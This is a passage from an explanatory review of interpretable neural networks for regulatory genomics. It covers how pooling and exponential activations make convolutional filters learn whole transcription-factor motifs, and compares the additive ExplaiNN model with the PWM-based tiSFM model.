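Predicted profiles seem to differ from measured ones in ways the usual accuracy measures miss. In *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models*, Cakmakci and Li (2026) hid some of the bases in a sequence and trained another network to guess them from the profile. It guessed considerably better from profiles predicted by BPNet than from measured ones, so the predictions are more closely tied to the exact sequence than the measurements are. ChromBPNet's corrected profiles were more like the measured ones in this respect. Cakmakci and Li suggest that training in stages may be the reason, but removing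 Tn5's preferences also removes some of the easiest clues to the hidden bases.

ChromBPNet's approach needs regions that contain little besides the bias. Such regions are hard to find for MNase-seq, an experiment that maps nucleosomes with another cutting enzyme, so McAnany and colleagues obtained the bias from PISA instead. In a heatmap, enzyme preference appears as a narrow diagonal band because it affects only the spot where the enzyme cuts. A base that helps position a nucleosome should affect both ends of the nucleosome equally, while a base that just attracts the enzyme affects only the nearby end. Aligning the tables for the two ends and subtracting one from the other leaves the enzyme's effect. The researchers used this to train a bias model for yeast, and the corrected network then recovered sequences known to position nucleosomes, including the motifs of the proteins Reb1 and Abf1.

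They tested this network by designing small mutations that should shift a nucleosome at the yeast gene *PHO5* and making the edits in living cells. The nucleosome moved as predicted in two of the three designs. In the third, the experiment did not confirm the stable nucleosome that the network had predicted.

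## When does a convolutional filter learn a whole motif?

A filter tends to learn a whole motif when the rest of the network cannot assemble it from pieces. Peter Koo and Sean Eddy concluded this in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks* (2019) by training networks that differed little except in their pooling layers. When the rest of the network can assemble the motif, training tends to produce a distributed representation, with only fragments of the motif in the first layer.

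Earlier results had already suggested that a network can be accurate without motifs in its filters. The few studies that had compared filters with a motif database found significant matches for fewer than half of the filters. DeepSEA, an early network, had filters only 8 bases wide, shorter than many motifs, and predicted about as well as networks with filters of 19 bases or more. Researchers still interpret filters as motifs. *WTKO-CNN* (2026), for example, interprets the 64 first-layer filters of an accessibility network by matching them to motifs in JASPAR.

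### Assembling a motif from pieces

Koo and Eddy explain the mechanism with a toy network in which one filter has learned GTG and another CAC. The network has to tell apart the three patterns CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N is any base. Both filters respond to all three, so the network can distinguish them only by the order of the two responses and the distance between them.

Pooling with size 3 divides the sequence into consecutive windows of three positions and keeps each filter's largest value in each window. Suppose a pattern starts at the beginning of a window, and each filter gives a 1 at the middle base of its match and 0 elsewhere. After pooling, the second layer receives these values:

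| Pattern | CAC filter, pool size 3 | GTG filter, pool size 3 | CAC filter, pool size 20 | GTG filter, pool size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GTGCAC | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CACNNNGTG | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 |

With pool size 3, a second-layer filter that spans three windows can detect any of the patterns. To find CACGTG, it needs positive weights for CAC in one window and GTG in the next. This works wherever the pattern starts, because the middles of the two pieces are three bases apart, or one window. In CACNNNGTG they are six bases apart, or two windows. A pattern like CACNGTG, where they are four bases apart, is harder to distinguish. The pieces fall one window apart from two of the three possible starting points, as in CACGTG, and two windows apart from the third, as in CACNNNGTG. A network can get around this by using more filters or by learning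 slightly more of the pattern in each.

With pool size 20, all three rows are the same. Some information about order remains if a window boundary falls between the two pieces, but for CACGTG this happens at only 3 of 20 starting points.

What happens next depends on how training adjusts the first layer. Suppose the network outputs a probability p that a sequence belongs to a class, and the correct label y is 1 or 0. With the usual loss for such tasks, the gradient for a first-layer weight w is

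∂Loss/∂w = (p − y) · ∂z/∂w

where z is the output before the network converts it to a probability. When the second layer can assemble the motif, p comes close to y, the first factor shrinks towards zero, and the GTG filter stops changing.

Now suppose the pooling is wide, the label is 1 for sequences with CACGTG and 0 for sequences with GTGCAC, and the two are equally common. The later layers get the same input for both, so their best prediction is p = 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.5 on every sequence. Only the first layer can reduce it. If GTG occupies the middle three columns of a seven-column filter, the two columns to its left line up with A and C in every positive sequence and with random bases in the negative ones. Training therefore raises the weights for A and C in those columns. The GTG filter becomes an ACGTG filter, which lets the network distinguish the two classes. Koo and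 Eddy call the end point of this process a localist representation, in which each filter holds a whole motif.

### Twelve motifs in random DNA

The test used 25,000 randomly generated sequences of 200 bases, each planted with one to five motifs from the JASPAR motifs of 12 TFs, so that the correct motifs were known. For each TF, the network had to predict whether that TF's motif was present in the sequence.

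Each network had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 bases wide, followed by a pooling layer, 128 second-layer filters of width 5, another pooling layer and a fully connected layer of 512 units. The first pool size varied from 1 (no pooling) to 100. The second varied inversely, keeping the product of the two at 100, so the fully connected layer received the same number of values in every network. After training, Koo and Eddy converted the first-layer filters to logos and used Tomtom, a standard tool, to compare them with known motifs.

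The table gives averages over five training runs. AU-ROC is the probability that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| First pool size | AU-ROC | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 92% |
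| 100 | 0.958 | 88% |

Without pooling, about one filter in 150 matched a planted motif. With a pool size of 25, nearly all did. The two networks were equally accurate, so their predictions alone would not have revealed that only one had a legible first layer.

The unpooled network also learned whole motifs, but in its second layer, where 85% of filters matched a planted motif. Koo and Eddy could check this because, without pooling, one can still trace a second-layer response to an exact stretch of sequence. When they inserted a third convolutional layer before the first pooling step, the match rates became 0% in the first layer, 0.6% in the second and 89% in the third. Whole motifs appeared in whichever layer came just before the wide pooling, which discards information about how the parts of a motif are arranged.

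### Position or size?

Wide pooling blurs positions and also shortens the first layer's output, and either effect might lead filters to learn whole motifs. Koo and Eddy separated the two effects by changing the stride, the distance between the starts of consecutive pooling windows. A window of 50 with a stride of 2 gives an output as long as that of ordinary pooling with size 2, and the two networks have the same number of parameters. With the wide, overlapping windows, 89% of filters matched a planted motif, against 0.7% with ordinary pooling. Blurring is therefore responsible, though the network with overlapping windows was also less accurate, with an AU-ROC of 0.921.

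The opposite test kept the pooling narrow but cut the width of the second layer's filters from 5 to 1, so that the layer could no longer combine neighbouring positions. Matches rose from 0.7% to 75%, and AU-ROC stayed at 0.969. This result is harder to explain in any other way, because the pooling after the first layer had not changed.

The difference between pool sizes was largest when the filters were only three bases long, too short for any of the planted motifs. With pool size 2, the network still reached an AU-ROC of 0.968, so its later layers must have built the motifs from three-base fragments. With pool size 50, it reached only 0.648.

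With pool size 25, 98% of nine-base filters matched a planted motif, compared with 3% at pool size 4. But several of the motifs, including those of SRF and MEF2A, are longer than nine bases, and the filters learned only a recognisable part of these. Tomtom can count such partial motifs as matches, so the percentages in all of these experiments may include filters that did not learn a whole motif.

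Adding filters to the network with pool size 25 lowered the match rate from 98% with 30 filters to 89% with 120. Koo and Eddy attribute this to the same shrinking gradient. Filters that happen to start close to a motif learn it first, which reduces the error and shrinks the gradient, so slower filters stop partway. This also makes the number of filters devoted to a motif a poor measure of its importance. All 12 motifs were equally common in the data, but some took up more filters than others, probably because they were easier to find from a random start.

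### Real binding data

Finding motifs planted in random DNA is easy, and a PWM would do it well. For a harder test, Koo and Eddy took about 294,000 stretches of the human genome, each 1,000 bases long and bound by at least one of the same 12 TFs in ChIP-seq experiments. They counted a filter as relevant if it matched the known motif of one of these TFs. AU-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a network finds the true sites without too many false positives, and is more informative than AU-ROC when positives are rare.

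| First pool size | AU-ROC | AU-PR | Filters matching a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.626 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.907 | 0.601 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.583 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.580 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.889 | 0.554 | 74% |

The filters again became interpretable as the pooling widened, but this time accuracy fell. The share of filters that held real motifs was probably higher than 75%, because regions bound by these 12 proteins also contain sites for many others. At pool size 25, 93% of filters matched a motif in JASPAR, though some of those matches will be spurious.

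Koo and Eddy suggest that the loss of accuracy comes from having too few filters. A network whose first-layer filters learn fragments can combine them into many different patterns, but one whose first-layer filters learn whole motifs can detect only as many patterns as it has filters in that layer. Real regulatory DNA contains far more than 30 useful patterns. If this is right, adding filters should raise accuracy. With pool size 25, AU-PR rose from 0.580 with 30 filters to 0.621 with 60, 0.628 with 90 and 0.637 with 120.

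The widest of these networks did better than the unpooled one, which had scored 0.626, so a designer can recover the lost accuracy by making the first layer wider. However, the widest network had four times as many first-layer filters, and the results include no unpooled network of that width, so the comparison does not show that a network can learn whole-motif filters without losing accuracy at the same width.

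It is less clear whether the extra filters were interpretable. The match rates printed for the widened networks on real DNA are identical, to the last decimal, to those for the synthetic data, which is almost certainly a copying error. Koo and Eddy do report that the 120-filter network found the motifs of Arid3, SP1 and STAT1, which the 30-filter version did not reliably detect.

### Exponential activations

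Wide pooling discards the positions of motifs along with the positions of their fragments, which rules it out for base-resolution networks like BPNet. It also leaves little spatial detail for further convolutional layers to use, so it suits shallow networks. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) avoids both problems by replacing the first layer's activation function instead of changing the pooling.

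An activation function is the operation that a network applies to each filter's match score h before passing it on. The usual choice is the familiar step of replacing negative scores with zero, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Koo and Ploenzke used the exponential function in the first layer and kept ReLU in the others:

ReLU(h) = max(0, h)

exponential(h) = eʰ

The GATA matrix from the beginning scored GATA at 5.7, the weaker match GACA at 3.4 and an unrelated window at −6.0. ReLU turns these scores into 5.7, 3.4 and 0, so the strong match counts less than twice as much as the weak one. The exponential turns them into about 299, 30 and 0.002, so the strong match counts ten times as much as the weak one.

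The arithmetic also favours keeping a motif in one filter. Suppose each half of a motif adds 3 to the match score when it is present and 0 when it is absent. One filter can hold the whole motif, or two filters can hold half each and a later layer can add their outputs:

| First layer | Both halves present | One half present |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, one whole-motif filter | 6 | 3 |
| ReLU, two half-motif filters | 6 | 3 |
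| Exponential, one whole-motif filter | 403 | 20 |
| Exponential, two half-motif filters | 40 | 21 |

With ReLU, splitting a motif across filters separates a complete site from half a site as well as a single whole-motif filter does. With the exponential, the whole-motif filter's output is 20 times higher for a complete site than for half a site, while the split filters' combined output is only about twice as high (40 versus 21). Later layers could still learn to separate those two values, so the exponential encourages whole-motif filters but doesn't guarantee them.

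Koo and Ploenzke explain the exponential activation's effect by how it amplifies background noise. A fragment such as GTG turns up about three times in 200 random bases. After ReLU, the filter's responses to these chance matches are modest, and deeper layers can learn to correct for them. After an exponential, the responses can be enormous, and the deeper layers cannot easily cancel them because they scale their inputs linearly. The network can then predict well only if its filters give the background low scores before the exponential is applied, and filters that require a longer pattern do this better.

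The activations before and after training are consistent with this account. With ReLU, about half of the first-layer units were active at the start, and training had to switch many off. With the exponential, nearly all units started with low values, and training raised a few to as much as 400 while the rest stayed low.

On the 12 planted motifs, Koo and Ploenzke compared a network with narrow pooling, one with wide pooling and a deeper one with four convolutional layers. With ReLU, hardly any filters in the narrow and deep networks matched a planted motif. With the exponential activation, 94% of filters in the narrow network and 95% in the deep one did, and accuracy was about the same. On the real binding data, switching from ReLU to the exponential raised relevant matches in the deep network from 1% to 58%. Many of the remaining filters resembled the motifs of TFs outside the 12, such as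 GATA1 and CTCF, and these appeared in all ten training runs. Koo and Ploenzke also retrained a copy of Basset, the accessibility network. The exponential raised the share of filters with a database match from 37% to 62%, and AU-PR was 0.486 with ReLU and 0.489 with the exponential.

An activation function seems to help filters learn whole motifs when it bends sharply some way above zero, which suppresses middling matches and amplifies good ones. Koo and Ploenzke shifted and bent ReLU and two other common functions to resemble an exponential for scores between −4 and 4, and the modified functions yielded motifs. When they reshaped the exponential to look like ReLU, the motifs largely disappeared, except in the network with wide pooling, which does not depend on the activation function to learn motifs. Steepness alone is not enough, since a ReLU with a slope of 400 did not yield motifs.

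When the random starting weights were too large, the filters stopped matching motifs but accuracy fell much less, so a designer who watched only accuracy might not notice the problem. Koo and Ploenzke advise using the exponential in only one layer, because using it in several can produce numbers too large to compute with.

### Cleaner attribution maps

Whole-motif filters also appear to improve post hoc analysis. In another synthetic task, a sequence counted as positive if it contained at least three motifs from a short list. Koo and Ploenzke measured how well attribution scores identified the bases of the planted motifs. Networks with exponential activations in the first layer did best with every attribution method they tried. Classification accuracy was a poor guide to attribution quality. A deep network with sigmoid activations classified sequences well but produced poor attribution maps.

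Majdandzic and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on real ATAC-seq profiles. The uncorrected maps showed known motifs more clearly when the first layer used an exponential activation, though with real data they could judge this only by eye. One possible reason for the difference is that a network that assembles motifs from fragments learns a rougher function, with gradients that change sharply between similar sequences, but nobody has established this.

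A designer can get better results from both readable filters and post hoc analysis by changing one function in the first layer of a black-box network and keeping the rest. The choice between the two is therefore less stark than the general debate suggests.

### Networks with attention

Many newer networks add other layers after the convolutions, such as attention layers, which compute how strongly each position draws on information from every other position. Researchers hope to use these strengths to infer interactions between motifs. But if the filters learn only fragments of motifs, a strong link between two filters may only mean that they detect two halves of the same motif.

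Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, tested whether the two design rules still hold in hybrid networks. They combined three convolutional front ends, one with wide pooling and two with narrow pooling, with several arrangements of attention and recurrent layers. On the planted-motif task, the networks with wide pooling learned whole motifs with either activation function, while those with narrow pooling did so only with the exponential. When the narrow-pooling networks used ReLU, their attention and recurrent layers apparently helped to assemble motifs from fragments, as a second convolutional layer does in a simpler network.

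Hardly any of this depended on which layers came after the convolutions. However, the experiments used only synthetic sequences. Ghotra and colleagues also reported the best three of ten training runs, because some of the deepest networks failed to train. The planted motifs had no preferred spacing, so the study did not test whether the attention layers could recover real motif syntax.

Pooling and activation functions only encourage filters to learn motifs, and some networks constrain their filters more directly. MuSeAM, the network in *Multinomial Convolutions for Joint Modeling of Regulatory Motifs and Sequence Activity Readouts*, requires every column of a first-layer filter to be a set of base probabilities, and passes on the log of the ratio between motif and background likelihoods. Its filters are therefore PWMs throughout training and need no conversion afterwards. MuSeAM was better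 than comparable networks with ordinary filters at predicting how strongly human enhancers drive a gene. However, a PWM can still describe half a motif, so this constraint doesn't ensure that a filter learns a whole one. ARGMINN, the network in *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, instead penalises filters that respond to overlapping bases.

### The rest of the network

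Even if every first-layer filter learns a whole motif, the first layer is a small part of the model. In Koo and Eddy's synthetic experiment, it had 30 × 19 × 4 = 2,280 filter weights, while the layers above it had about 156,000. A complete set of logos for the first layer would therefore cover between 1% and 2% of the weights, and the rest determine how the network uses the motifs.

A filter's logo does not show whether the motif raises or lowers a prediction. In a network with 12 outputs, it also does not show which outputs the filter affects, since every filter feeds into all of them through the same shared layers. The readability of a logo is not a reliable guide to how much its filter influences the predictions. Logos also do not show whether two motifs have to occur together, or in what order.

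Researchers can estimate a filter's influence by setting its output to zero and recording how the predictions change. Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023) object in *ExplaiNN* that this takes a lot of computation and depends on arbitrary thresholds. The method can also miss the influence of two filters that hold the same motif, because removing either one may not change the predictions. Deleting one of two redundant binding sites has the same problem.

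## Can a prediction be a sum over motif detectors?

In a linear model, each input's coefficient is the amount the output changes when that input rises by one. One could read a network of whole-motif filters the same way if each filter contributed to the output separately. Two designs from 2023 come close to this. ExplaiNN learns its motifs and adds up the outputs of many one-filter networks. tiSFM, short for "totally interpretable sequence-to-function model", starts from 862 known PWMs. It also ends in a weighted sum, but first lets the motifs strengthen or weaken one another.

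### One small network per input

The idea behind ExplaiNN comes from models of tabular data. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, began with a standard statistical form, the generalized additive model:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

The inputs x₁ to x_K might be a patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements. E[y] is the expected outcome, and g converts it to a scale on which effects add up, such as log-odds when E[y] is a probability. Each f is a curve that depends on only one input. Statisticians first fitted these curves with smooth functions and later with large collections of decision trees. Agarwal and colleagues used a small neural network for each curve and trained all the networks together.

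Each network takes in a single number, so anyone can plot its output over the whole range of that number. In a model of Californian house prices, for example, the curve for longitude jumps around San Francisco and Los Angeles. The plots show exactly how the model computes a prediction, so Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations does not arise. A model with several related outputs can use the same small networks for all of them, with separate weights for each output's sum.

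Unlike a value in such a column, the base at position 57 of a DNA sequence means little by itself, because a motif can start anywhere. ExplaiNN therefore gives each small network the whole sequence but only one filter.

### Inside ExplaiNN

Novakovsky and colleagues call each of these small networks a unit. Its filter is 19 bases wide and slides along the sequence as usual. The unit rescales the match scores, applies the exponential activation that helps filters learn whole motifs, and keeps the largest value in each window of seven positions. A hidden layer of 100 nodes then combines these values into a single number, which a final ReLU keeps from going below zero. For a sequence S and an output c, such as binding by one particular TF, the prediction is

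z_c(S) = β_c + Σₖ w_ck · uₖ(S)

where uₖ(S) is the number from unit k, w_ck is that unit's weight for output c, and β_c is a constant. For yes-or-no tasks, the network converts z to a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here is an invented example with three units and two outputs, for one sequence that contains a good FOX motif:

| Unit | Unit output | Weight for FOXA1 | Contribution to FOXA1 | Weight for CTCF | Contribution to CTCF |
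|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOX-like | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| CTCF-like | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| GATA-like | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | | −2.5 |
| Total (z) | | | 1.3 | | −2.8 |

The probability of binding is 0.79 for FOXA1 and 0.06 for CTCF. If a mutation destroyed the FOX motif and the first unit's output fell to zero, z for FOXA1 would drop by exactly 3.0, to −1.7, and the probability would drop to 0.15. The contributions, which Novakovsky and colleagues call unit importance scores, are already terms of the sum, so no separate attribution method is necessary. To summarise a unit's role across a dataset, they take its median score over correctly predicted sequences that contain a strong match to its filter. The weights alone are a rougher guide, because a unit can have a large weight for an output but rarely be active on the relevant sequences.

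The sum is as readable as the one in a neural additive model, but its units are harder to read. Pooling reduces a sequence of 200 bases to 26 values, so a unit's output depends on 26 numbers and can't be plotted as a curve. A unit's filter has 76 weights, while the layers above it have 2,700. The unit's logo shows which pattern it detects, but not how its output depends on the number of copies of that pattern or their positions.

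### What the units learned

Novakovsky and colleagues first trained ExplaiNN to predict which of 50 TFs bind to accessible stretches of human DNA. Accuracy levelled off at around 100 units, where it was close to the accuracy of DanQ, a less transparent network with convolutional and recurrent layers. To judge the filters, they grouped similar JASPAR motifs into binding modes. The 50 TFs covered 33 of these modes.

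| Network | How they extracted the motifs | Binding modes recovered, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| ExplaiNN, 100 units | Filters | 19 |
| ExplaiNN, 300 units | Filters | 21 |
| DanQ | Filters | 19 |
| DanQ | DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco | 20 |

ExplaiNN thus recovered about as many modes as the full post hoc procedure did on DanQ, with much less work. But all of these analyses missed more than a third of the modes, and tripling the number of units recovered only two more.

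The weights mostly agreed with known biology. Units with FOX motifs had high weights for FOXA1, and one of them was also important for the androgen receptor. FOXA1 helps regulate that receptor's activity in prostate cells. To get a comparable result from DanQ, Novakovsky and colleagues had to switch off its seven FOX filters one at a time. When they trained ExplaiNN on accessibility data from human pancreatic islets, RFX-like units were important in cells that make a lot of hormone, and AP1-like units were important in cells that make little. The original study of those cells had found the same pattern.

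ExplaiNN also served as a motif-discovery tool, with a separate 100-unit model for each of 163 TFs. For 139 of the TFs, the filter that best predicted binding belonged to one of the ten most important units. The filters could represent quite complex patterns. Nuclear receptors, a family of TFs, often bind two half-sites side by side. For the 12 receptors with enough data, ExplaiNN learned motifs that resembled the full JASPAR entries, while STREME, a standard motif-finding program, often returned only half of the motif.

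Comparisons by other groups have been less favourable. Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities*, tested ten motif-finding tools on new data for human TFs. Although its own developers ran it, ExplaiNN performed worse than the other tools when the training and test data both came from genomic DNA. Vorontsov and colleagues suggest that it may have had too little training data. In the ARGMINN paper, *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, ExplaiNN found all 11 relevant motifs in simulated datasets, but nearly always in two or three copies. Its version was closer to the true motif than the best filter of an ordinary convolutional network for nine of the 11 motifs, but less close than TF-MoDISco's version for ten.

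Redundant units make the final layer harder to interpret. When ExplaiNN was trained on accessibility data from HL-60 leukaemia cells, nine of its units learned a CTCF motif. Any single unit's weight can be misleading in such a model, so measuring how much CTCF motifs matter requires adding up all nine contributions.

### Two copies of one motif, or one copy of each

Summing also limits the rules ExplaiNN can learn. Novakovsky and colleagues showed this with fruit fly enhancers, using the training data of DeepSTARR, a conventional convolutional network. As in the spacing experiments on BPNet, they placed pairs of motifs at varying distances in random sequences and recorded how much the predicted activity differed from the sum of the two separate effects. They used the motifs of three TFs, Dref, Ohler1 and Ohler6, and the meaningless sequence GGGCT as a control.

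DeepSTARR's predictions rose as two different motifs were placed closer together, but ExplaiNN's did not and were much the same as with the control. With two copies of the same motif, both networks' predictions depended on distance for Dref and Ohler6, but the networks disagreed for Ohler1.

This follows from the formula. Write z(A,B) for the prediction with both motifs present, z(A) and z(B) for the predictions with one, and z(∅) for the prediction with neither. The interaction between the motifs is

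I = z(A,B) − z(A) − z(B) + z(∅)

Suppose one unit responds only to A. Its output is high in the first two terms, which have opposite signs, and low in the last two, which also have opposite signs, so its total contribution to I is zero. The same holds for a unit that responds only to B. Both contributions are zero for any choice of weights and any distance between the motifs.

Two copies of A, however, both register in the same unit. The hidden layer receives all 26 pooled values, so it can learn to weight two nearby matches more than twice as heavily as one. Novakovsky and colleagues tested this by training a version in which each unit passed on only its single highest match. Two equally good copies have the same maximum as one, and the effects of distance disappeared.

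A sum over motif detectors can still capture some combinations of motifs. A 19-base filter can hold two short motifs at a fixed spacing, as it did for the half-sites of nuclear receptors, so ExplaiNN can treat a rigid pair as one long motif. An additive model with a threshold can also require two motifs together, if neither reaches the threshold alone.

It cannot represent rules about which motifs belong together. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* proves this with four motifs. Suppose that every sequence contains exactly two of them and that a protein binds only if the pair is A with B or C with D. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts that the motifs add to the prediction, and t the threshold for binding. The two binding pairs require

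a + b ≥ t and c + d ≥ t, so a + b + c + d ≥ 2t

but the pairs A with C and B with D must not bind, which requires

a + c < t and b + d < t, so a + b + c + d < 2t

Some real proteins bind DNA in ways that a sum over motif detectors can struggle to capture. The transcription factor REST, for example, binds a motif in two halves, which must be in the right order and orientation but can be several bases apart. On simulated REST sites that tested these requirements, ExplaiNN, which sums the outputs of separate motif detectors, classified 73.4% of sequences correctly. ARGMINN, which lets motifs interact, classified 90.9% correctly.

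It is hard to tell how often such rules matter in real genomes. Novakovsky and colleagues were struck by how well ExplaiNN performed without them. They suggest that interactions between different motifs may be rare, or so specific to individual enhancers that a model trained on the whole genome cannot learn them. They also propose using the performance gap between ExplaiNN and a less constrained network as a rough measure of how much interactions matter in a dataset. But this gap is ambiguous, because the two networks usually also differ in other ways, such as depth and number of filters.

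### Starting from known motifs

By contrast, Balcı, Ebeid and colleagues (2023), in *An intrinsically interpretable neural network architecture for sequence-to-function learning*, filled the first layer of their network, tiSFM, with 862 PWMs for mouse TFs from the cisBP database, so every filter was labelled with a TF before training began. The PWM scores then pass through four steps, and each value corresponds to a single motif until the last step.

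The first step turns raw PWM scores into matches between 0 and 1. If hᵢ(j) is the score of motif i at position j, the match is

sᵢ(j) = σ(aᵢ · hᵢ(j) + bᵢ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training sets the scale aᵢ and the offset bᵢ, which together act as a soft threshold for that motif. The GATA matrix from the beginning scored GATA at 5.7 and the weaker match GACA at 3.4. With a scale of 2 and an offset of −9, these scores become 0.92 and 0.10.

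The second step reduces the matches along the sequence to one number per motif. It computes a weighted average in which better matches can have more weight:

mᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢ(j) · sᵢ(j), with vᵢ(j) = exp(αᵢ sᵢ(j)) / Σⱼ′ exp(αᵢ sᵢ(j′))

The trainable number αᵢ controls how heavily the average favors strong matches. When αᵢ is zero, all positions count equally, and as it grows, the average approaches the best match. For example, one invented sequence with four positions has matches of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1.

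| αᵢ | One good site | Two good sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Very large (maximum) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The model in effect counts sites when αᵢ is low, and only detects whether there is a good site when αᵢ is high.

The third step lets motifs affect one another through a matrix A, which has a row and a column for every motif:

xᵢ = mᵢ · σ(Σₖ A_ik mₖ)

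Suppose motif 1 has a pooled value of 0.8 and its only nonzero entry in A is a 4 for motif 2. If motif 2 is absent, the factor is σ(0) = 0.5 and motif 1's value becomes 0.40. If motif 2 has a value of 0.5, the factor is σ(2) = 0.88 and motif 1's value becomes 0.70. This multiplication, which ExplaiNN lacks, lets tiSFM represent heterotypic interactions. But it happens after pooling has removed the positions, so the strength of an interaction cannot depend on distance or orientation. All cell types also share A, although two proteins can interact only in cells that make both.

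The last step is the weighted sum, y_c = γ_c + Σᵢ B_ci xᵢ, with one coefficient for each motif in each cell type. Many of the 862 PWMs are near-duplicates, so the model could split one effect among several coefficients. Balcı and colleagues therefore started from the trained model and gradually increased a penalty that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The remaining motifs became less similar to one another, and the best-performing versions of the model had many zero coefficients.

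### What tiSFM's parameters showed

Balcı and colleagues trained tiSFM on ATAC-seq data from 81 types of mouse immune cell, mostly combined into eight lineages. tiSFM predicted these data more accurately than AI-TAC, a conventional convolutional network built for them. The researchers standardised each region's accessibility across cell types, so a coefficient describes what makes a region more open in one lineage than in the others.

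The largest coefficients for B cells included those of Pax5 and Ebf1, which direct cells into that lineage, and Irf4, which also has a known role there. Cebpb and Sfpi1 had large coefficients for myeloid cells, as did Rorc and Eomes for innate lymphoid cells, and all four are established regulators. In all ten training runs, each with different held-out data, the motifs of Pax5, Ebf1, Cebp, Sfpi1 and Rorc had coefficients among the ten largest for their lineages. The runs shared most of their training data, so their agreement shows that the result is stable but not that it would recur in a new experiment. T cells gave less consistent results, which fits the AI-TAC study's suggestion that cells become T cells by default.

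Predicting how accessibility changes when one cell type develops into the next was harder. Balcı and colleagues examined only the transitions for which tiSFM explained more than 5% of the variance, a low threshold. Even so, the model gave a large negative coefficient to Zbtb7b, a repressor that CD4 cells need, at the point where T cells split into CD4 and CD8 types. It also assigned the effects of Pax5 and Ebf1 to one step in B cell development.

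The pooling parameters tended towards the maximum for motifs with high information content, which tolerate few substitutions, and towards the average for motifs with low information content. CTCF's parameter was the closest to the maximum. Balcı and colleagues expected this pattern on biochemical grounds, because a TF that binds weakly should depend more on having several sites. The correlation is strong, but the explanation is less certain. Vorontsov and colleagues found that a motif's information content depends largely on which experiment and which software produced it, which makes information content a doubtful measure of how a protein binds.

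The interaction matrix is harder to use because, although each entry has a clear definition, there are too many to read. It has 862 × 862 entries, or about 743,000, which is most of the model's parameters. Balcı and colleagues therefore summed the absolute values in each column to measure a motif's total influence on the others. CTCF had the largest total, followed by Cxxc1 and Ikzf1, and all three had small coefficients in the final layer. This is plausible for CTCF, which helps fold the genome in most cells and so cannot distinguish one lineage from another. Cxxc1 and Ikzf1 have short motifs, which often occur by chance, and their influence might partly reflect a region's general base composition.

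### Learned or supplied?

Novakovsky and colleagues also trained an ordinary ExplaiNN model with 300 units on the AI-TAC data. This allows a fairly direct comparison between learned and supplied motifs:

| Lineage | ExplaiNN (learned filters) | tiSFM (supplied motifs) |
|---|---|---|
| B cells | POU, EBF, PAX | Pax5, Ebf1, Irf4 |
| Myeloid cells | SPI, CEBP, Krüppel zinc fingers | Sfpi1, Cebpb |
| Innate lymphoid cells | NR1, TBX, REL | Rorc, Eomes |
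| T cells | TCF3, TCF7, Ets, AP1 | Lef1, Tcf7l2, Egr3, Gata3 |

The lists largely agree, even where the names differ. Rorc belongs to the NR1 family and Eomes to the TBX family, and Lef1 and Tcf7l2 have motifs much like TCF7's. ExplaiNN's filters are labelled with families because a learned filter usually matches several related database entries. tiSFM's filters are labelled with single proteins, but only because each filter started as one entry, and the sequence data hardly distinguish between related proteins. For example, tiSFM gave Hoxc9 a high coefficient for blood stem cells, where it has no established role. Balcı and colleagues think the protein responsible is Hoxa9, which has a very similar motif and is important in making blood.

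Supplied motifs may also fit the data badly. Novakovsky and colleagues tested this by setting ExplaiNN's filters to JASPAR profiles and freezing them. The largest version had 1,492 units, one for each orientation of the 746 vertebrate profiles, but it predicted much worse than the 300-unit model with learned filters. Some units were still informative, such as one with the Lef1 motif, which was important for T cells.

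When training could adjust the JASPAR filters, accuracy recovered almost to AI-TAC's level, but more than 35% of the filters changed so much that they no longer matched their original profiles. One filter started as the TFAP2C motif and contributed nothing while frozen. After training, it resembled the EBF1 motif and its unit was important for B cells, so anyone relying on the original label would have credited the wrong protein.

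tiSFM's filters seem to have kept their identities much better. Balcı and colleagues trained the rest of the model with the PWMs frozen, then released them for about ten more rounds of training. Afterwards, 92% of the filters were still closer to their own starting motif than to any other. Most of the exceptions were harmless, such as a Dlx1 filter that ended up closest to the motif of Dlx3.

Part of the contrast comes from how each group measured change. A filter can change a lot and still be closer to its starting motif than to any other, which is a weaker requirement than a statistically significant match. The mean squared difference between old and new PWMs was 0.04, or a typical change of about 0.2 per entry, which is small for log-odds but not for probabilities. The order of training probably matters too. tiSFM's later layers had already adapted to its filters by the time the filters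 could change, so there was less error left to alter them. ExplaiNN's JASPAR filters could change from the start, so an irrelevant one could become useful.

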